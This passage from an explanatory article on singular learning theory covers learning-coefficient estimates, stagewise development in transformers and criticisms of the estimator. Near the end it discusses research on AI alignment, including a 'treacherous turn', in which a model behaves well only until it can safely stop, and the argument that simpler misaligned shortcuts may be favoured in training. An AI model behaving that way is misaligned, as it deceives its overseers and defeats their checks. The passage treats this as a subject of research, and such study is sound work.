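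For these polygons, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 such directions for the 6-gon and gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth arrow and its negative bias don't affect the loss either. These account for three more parameters, so λ = 14/2 = 7. In a variant of the 5-gon, the sixth bias is 1/12, so the model outputs the average value of the feature it doesn't represent. Here all three parameters must take specific values, so λ is again 8.5.

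| Arrangement | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) |
| 5-gon with positive sixth bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) |

All three SGLD estimates in the last column are too high, by 6 to 17 per cent, though the errors are only about one standard deviation. Two of the estimates are above 9, although λ can't exceed half the parameter count, which is 9 here.

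The 6-gon has the lower loss and the 5-gon the lower λ, so the posterior should prefer the 5-gon when data are scarce and the 6-gon later. The free energy of the 6-gon minus that of the 5-gon is approximately

−0.02055·n + 1.5·log n + 2.7535

which changes sign at n = 601. The last term comes from the prior, a standard Gaussian that favours small weights. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so the prior gives it less probability. Without this term the formula would put the transition at about 445.

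Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each n and classified each sample by counting the corners of the polygon and the positive biases. The most common arrangement switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. With five features instead of six, the samples showed the predicted move from a 4-gon to a 5-gon. The samples also confirmed that a 4-gon with a positive fifth bias never dominates, although its loss is lower than the plain 4-gon's.

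The agreement is good, but the exact number is somewhat uncertain. The theory doesn't determine the constant term, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the prior supplies most of it. The likelihood printed in the paper also contains a factor of ½ that is missing from the losses in the table. Including that factor would move the predicted transition to about 1,300, so the samples match the theory only if the sampler left it out. The usable range of n is also narrow. Below 400 the classification becomes unreliable, and at 4,000 the sampler gets stuck in whichever arrangement it reaches first.

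### From the posterior to SGD

The theory makes no such prediction for SGD, so Chen and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 examples to see what would happen. They started one set of runs near a 4-gon, so that training would pass through arrangements with a high loss. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss plateaued at the levels of known polygons, then dropped suddenly, and λ̂ rose at each drop. But fewer than ten of the 30 runs in the first set had such a transition.

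The transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest in the posterior, never appeared in SGD training. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may just be improbable at any given step. A posterior can shift its probability between distant regions, but SGD has to pass through the weights in between, where the loss may be high.

They therefore proposed a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of observations. If the constant terms are ignored, λ must then rise when the loss falls. A training run that lowered both would count against the hypothesis.

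Chen and colleagues observed eight kinds of transition in SGD training. Their free energy curves suggest an antecedent for six of them and are inconclusive for the other two, which both start from 4-gons in which three of the four corner units never activate. For these two, the predicted transitions occur at such small n that slight changes in λ or the constants could remove them.

Even the six favourable cases rely mostly on estimates of λ. The loss isn't analytic at the 4-gons, and nobody has derived their exact coefficients for six features. Both values of λ are known only for the move from the 5-gon to its variant with a positive sixth bias. For that move, the same formula predicts that the variant becomes more probable than the plain 5-gon under the posterior at about n = 1,600, well after the 6-gon has become more probable than either. SGD made the move with 1,000 examples, when the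 plain 5-gon was still more probable than the variant. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but it shows that the hypothesis implies little about what SGD will do on a given dataset.

During training, the estimate λ̂ was negative for some of the most degenerate 4-gons, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. This happened because the sampler had moved into a region with a lower loss than its starting point. Chen and colleagues still found that λ̂ ranked the arrangements in the right order. They removed the negative values by making the steps 20 to 2,000 times smaller, running longer chains and discarding any chain with more than 5 per cent of its samples below the starting loss. But they chose the step sizes by hand for each group of polygons, which they couldn't do along a training run because they didn't know in advance which polygon it would reach.

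## Measurements on trained networks and the link to AI alignment

Nobody knows the exact learning coefficient of an image classifier or a language model, so researchers can only compare one estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) with another. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on the small labelled photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset. They varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next) each went with lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so they could not have used it to detect the difference. Penalising large weights also went with lower estimates.

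This pattern fits the idea that less complex networks generalise better. But a higher learning rate changes many things about a network, and the lower LLC may be a by-product with no effect on accuracy. Testing this would require changing the LLC while keeping the training settings fixed. Lau and colleagues note that they can't calibrate the ResNet18 estimates, and use them only to compare networks that differ in a single setting.

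### Stages in two transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC through training. Wei, one of the six authors, advised on technical details, including the assumptions behind LLC estimation, and helped with the writing, according to the contribution statement. Murfet came up with the idea of dividing training into stages by the LLC.

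Their language model was a small transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. They estimated its LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and drew a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Training steps | Main change found |
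| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone (bigrams) |
| 900 to 6,500 | Starts using token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms the first half of an induction circuit, while the estimated LLC falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Completes the circuit and starts learning from the context |
| After 17,000 | None |

An induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Its previous-token heads record which token came before each token, and its induction heads use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

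The second model had about 50,000 parameters. Each input was a list of examples (x, y) from a randomly chosen noisy linear function, followed by a new x whose y the model had to predict. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict roughly zero, which is the best prediction that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 the estimated LLC fell sharply. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change after that.

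Other random seeds gave similar stages, and statistics based on the Hessian did not show clear boundaries in the regression model. It's still hard to judge how closely the stages match the changes, because the researchers chose what to look for after drawing the boundaries, and a network early in training is always learning something. One could test this by drawing boundaries at random and counting how often equally interesting changes appear between them. Hoogland and colleagues use the word "drives" in their title, but they leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

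The falls in the LLC are also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which rules out a transition that lowers both the loss and the LLC, unless the constant terms in the free energy matter. The regression model's loss on typical inputs and its estimated LLC fell together for 280,000 steps. If the estimates are right, this counts against the hypothesis, or at least against extending it from sudden jumps to gradual change. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the weights that went to zero explain part of the fall in the LLC, but they call a full theoretical account an open problem.

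### Choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune

Developers often pretrain a network on a large dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, Munn and Wei (2025) asked which pretrained checkpoint is the best starting point for fine-tuning. Michael Munn works at Google Research, and he and Wei contributed equally to the paper.

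Munn and Wei favor the checkpoint with the lowest free energy on the new task, because many of the weight settings near it suit that task. When the new task has few examples, a simple checkpoint can therefore beat one with a lower loss. Developers usually don't have the new data during pretraining, so Munn and Wei use the free energy on the pretraining data instead.

They justify this substitution with an inequality that bounds the leading terms of the new task's free energy, provided that no example is more than M times as common in the new data as in the old. As stated, the inequality can fail. Suppose the pretraining data are flips of a fair coin, the closest the model can get is a 25 per cent chance of heads, and the new data are all heads. Then M = 2 and the loss on the new data is log 4 = 1.39, but the bound is only 0.98 (the complexity terms can be equal on both sides). The inequality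 does hold if the checkpoint reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly, but no real checkpoint does, so the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments.

Munn and Wei pretrained ResNet18 on 64 classes of images with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. They then fine-tuned each network for 100 steps on new classes in two tests. The first used 20 classes with 480 training images each. The second used five classes with five training images each, and they averaged accuracy over 100 such tasks. They compared the free energy with two other measures, geometric complexity (how sharply a network's features vary with its input) and neural collapse (how tightly images of the same class cluster in its last layer). The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning.

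| Measure during pretraining | 20 classes, 480 images each | Five classes, five images each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free energy | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse | −0.632 | −0.188 |

Free energy has a clear advantage when data are scarce and a slight one otherwise. Experiments with the mini-ImageNet dataset and the VGG architecture gave similar results. However, the comparison omits an obvious alternative predictor, the network's accuracy on new images of the pretraining classes. Lau and colleagues had found that the same three settings raise this accuracy, so it might predict success at fine-tuning just as well. Munn and Wei acknowledge that their theory guarantees good predictions only if the fine-tuning is itself Bayesian, and that the free energy is still hard to compute for models with tens of billions of parameters.

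### What the estimates measure

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates anyway by pulling the sampler back strongly towards its starting point.

This biases the estimate downwards. A direction in which the loss is c·w² adds nβc/(2nβc + γ) instead of ½, where γ is the strength of the pull. In the language model, nβ was about 21.7 and the researchers give γ as 100, so such a direction adds 0.15 if c = 1 and 0.41 if c = 10. A fall in the estimate may therefore mean only that the loss has become less curved.

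The same effect could explain part of the ResNet18 result, unless the pull there was weak. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that the learning rate in full-batch gradient descent acts like a penalty on curvature. Networks trained at higher learning rates could then get lower estimates even if they all had the same λ.

*Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a broader objection, which would apply even to a perfect sampler. The essay considers a network with 128 hidden tanh units, 256 weights and no biases that has to learn the zero function. It expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which oscillate more as their degree rises. The higher terms are so small that with n observations only about the first (log n)² of them noticeably affect the loss. Each term adds at most about ½ to the estimate λ̂, so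 the estimate stays far below its infinite-data value, which the essay puts at 64, until n is extremely large. In the essay's sampling experiment, λ̂ also grew roughly as the square of log n. On this account, networks at realistic data sizes are much more degenerate than their singularities would suggest, because there are directions in which the loss changes too little for the data to detect.

However, the figure of 64 is wrong. Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula for this kind of network gives λ = 5.65 for 128 units. Sixty-four is the coefficient at a typical solution, where the outer weights are all zero and the inner weights are not. The most degenerate solution has a lower coefficient, contrary to the essay's assumption. By the essay's own count, λ̂ could reach 5.65 once about 12 terms matter, whereas reaching 64 would take 128 terms. The example therefore doesn't show that λ̂ can't reach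 the theoretical limit.

The general point still stands, because λ̂ depends on the scale at which it is measured. The essay accepts that singularities can explain λ̂ in linear and shallow quadratic networks, and in models with only about 20 parameters. Much of the best evidence for the estimator comes from these exceptions, specifically from deep linear networks and a toy model with 18 parameters. Its accuracy there is little evidence that it measures singularities in a transformer. The essay accepts λ̂ as a measure of effective complexity at a given amount of data, and says that its objection doesn't affect the empirical results. Lau and colleagues' practice of using only relative values for such networks is compatible with this view.

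### Developmental interpretability

The transformer study belongs to developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms in networks during training. Jesse Hoogland and others set it out in July 2023 in the LessWrong post *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Hoogland, who works at the AI safety research organisation Timaeus, discussed his hopes for the theory in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He hopes it will make it possible to know when a model's benchmark results will predict its behaviour after release, and "someday" to detect that a model is planning a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well only until it can safely stop.

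The LLC appeals to these researchers because it can reveal a change inside a network before anyone knows what to look for, although someone still has to work out what changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus.

Later work in the programme has started to test predictions by intervening. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* estimates how a network's loss near its current weights would respond to a small change in the training data. In one experiment, a transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate grids in which occupied squares connect the bottom to the top. The estimates implied that the network would learn to make this connection more easily from sparser grids. The researchers retrained the network on different mixtures, and it did learn faster from the sparser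 ones. This experiment tested a prediction about data, but it did not test the claim that changes in degeneracy cause structure to form.

Simon and colleagues, who work outside the programme, want a "mechanics" of the training process modelled on physics. They think developmental interpretability shares their goal but uses different tools, and they expect both approaches to benefit from sharing them. They discuss it as one of several other perspectives, separately from the five bodies of work they present as evidence that a theory is emerging. Their assessment is friendly, but it gives singular learning theory a much smaller role than Murfet, Wei and colleagues did in 2020.

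### The alignment case

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI alignment, defined as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Wei is the fourth of eight authors, and this is the most direct statement on alignment that she has co-authored. The paper assumes the problem is important and argues about what solving it requires.

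Two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. They may then behave differently in new situations, so testing alone can't show that a system is safe. Most alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing the data that a model learns from. Developers therefore control the model's internal structure only indirectly, and nobody understands well how the data shape it.

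Singular learning theory gives the paper a precise example of what could go wrong. Suppose the training data specify the desired behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest loss. A misaligned solution has a slightly higher loss but is simpler, with a lower λ. If the lower-order terms cancel, the posterior prefers the misaligned solution as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

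Suppose the misaligned solution is a shortcut that fails only in rare cases, so its loss is higher by 0.000001, while its λ is lower by 1,000. The posterior would then put more probability on the shortcut until n reached about 24 billion.

The formula is sound to leading order, but applying it to alignment takes two further assumptions. The first is that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. In support, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study by Liam Carroll and others of transformers that learn linear regression. During training, the networks first approached a solution that generalises, with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to one that memorises, with a higher LLC. This fits the predicted order, but here the simpler solution was the one that generalised.

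The other assumption is that misaligned solutions tend to be simpler. The paper's reason is that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rough heuristic that fits most training examples may need fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned solution to the same realistic task. If the aligned solution were simpler, the same formula would favour it.

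The paper proposes developing a mathematical foundation for interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. It also proposes "patterning", its term for learning which patterns in the data produce which behaviour. It identifies reinforcement learning as a further difficulty, because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from.

The authors also answer the objection that trial and error will be enough. They reply that engineers built steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics to keep them safe at extreme pressures and temperatures. Another objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. The authors respond by pointing to the interpretable structure that researchers have already found in large language models, though they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach.

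### Wei's talks and recent work

Wei presents her work mainly to statisticians and mathematicians. Her CV lists an "invitation" to singular learning theory at Peking University in May 2023, but not the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit of the same year. In January 2024 she and Peter Bartlett organised the first Deep Learning Down Under, a week-long workshop in Lorne, Australia. Her website lists talks she gave on degeneracy, the learning coefficient and the toy model of superposition at universities and conferences in Hanoi, Hangzhou, Singapore, Paris and Zurich during 2024 and early 2025.

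In May 2025 she gave a talk at University College London on turning pretrained transformers into "Bayesian engines". All her listed talks from June 2025 to April 2026 are on the same subject. Much of the work concerns TabPFN, a transformer that other researchers trained on a vast range of artificial datasets. Given a small table of labelled examples, it predicts the label of a new row without further training, and its predictions are approximately Bayesian.

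*TabMGP* (2025), which Wei co-wrote, uses these predictions to measure uncertainty. It has TabPFN predict a label for a new row, adds the row and label to the table, and repeats this many times. It then calculates the quantity of interest from the enlarged table. Repeating the whole procedure gives a range of values that serves as a posterior. The procedure never needs a posterior over the transformer's weights, so it avoids the singular geometry that Wei's earlier papers had to deal with. General language models are less suitable for it, because their training isn't aimed at Bayesian prediction and their answers can depend on the order of the examples. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Ng and colleagues, including Wei, 2026) addresses the related problem of separating the uncertainty that more data would remove from the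 noise that would remain.
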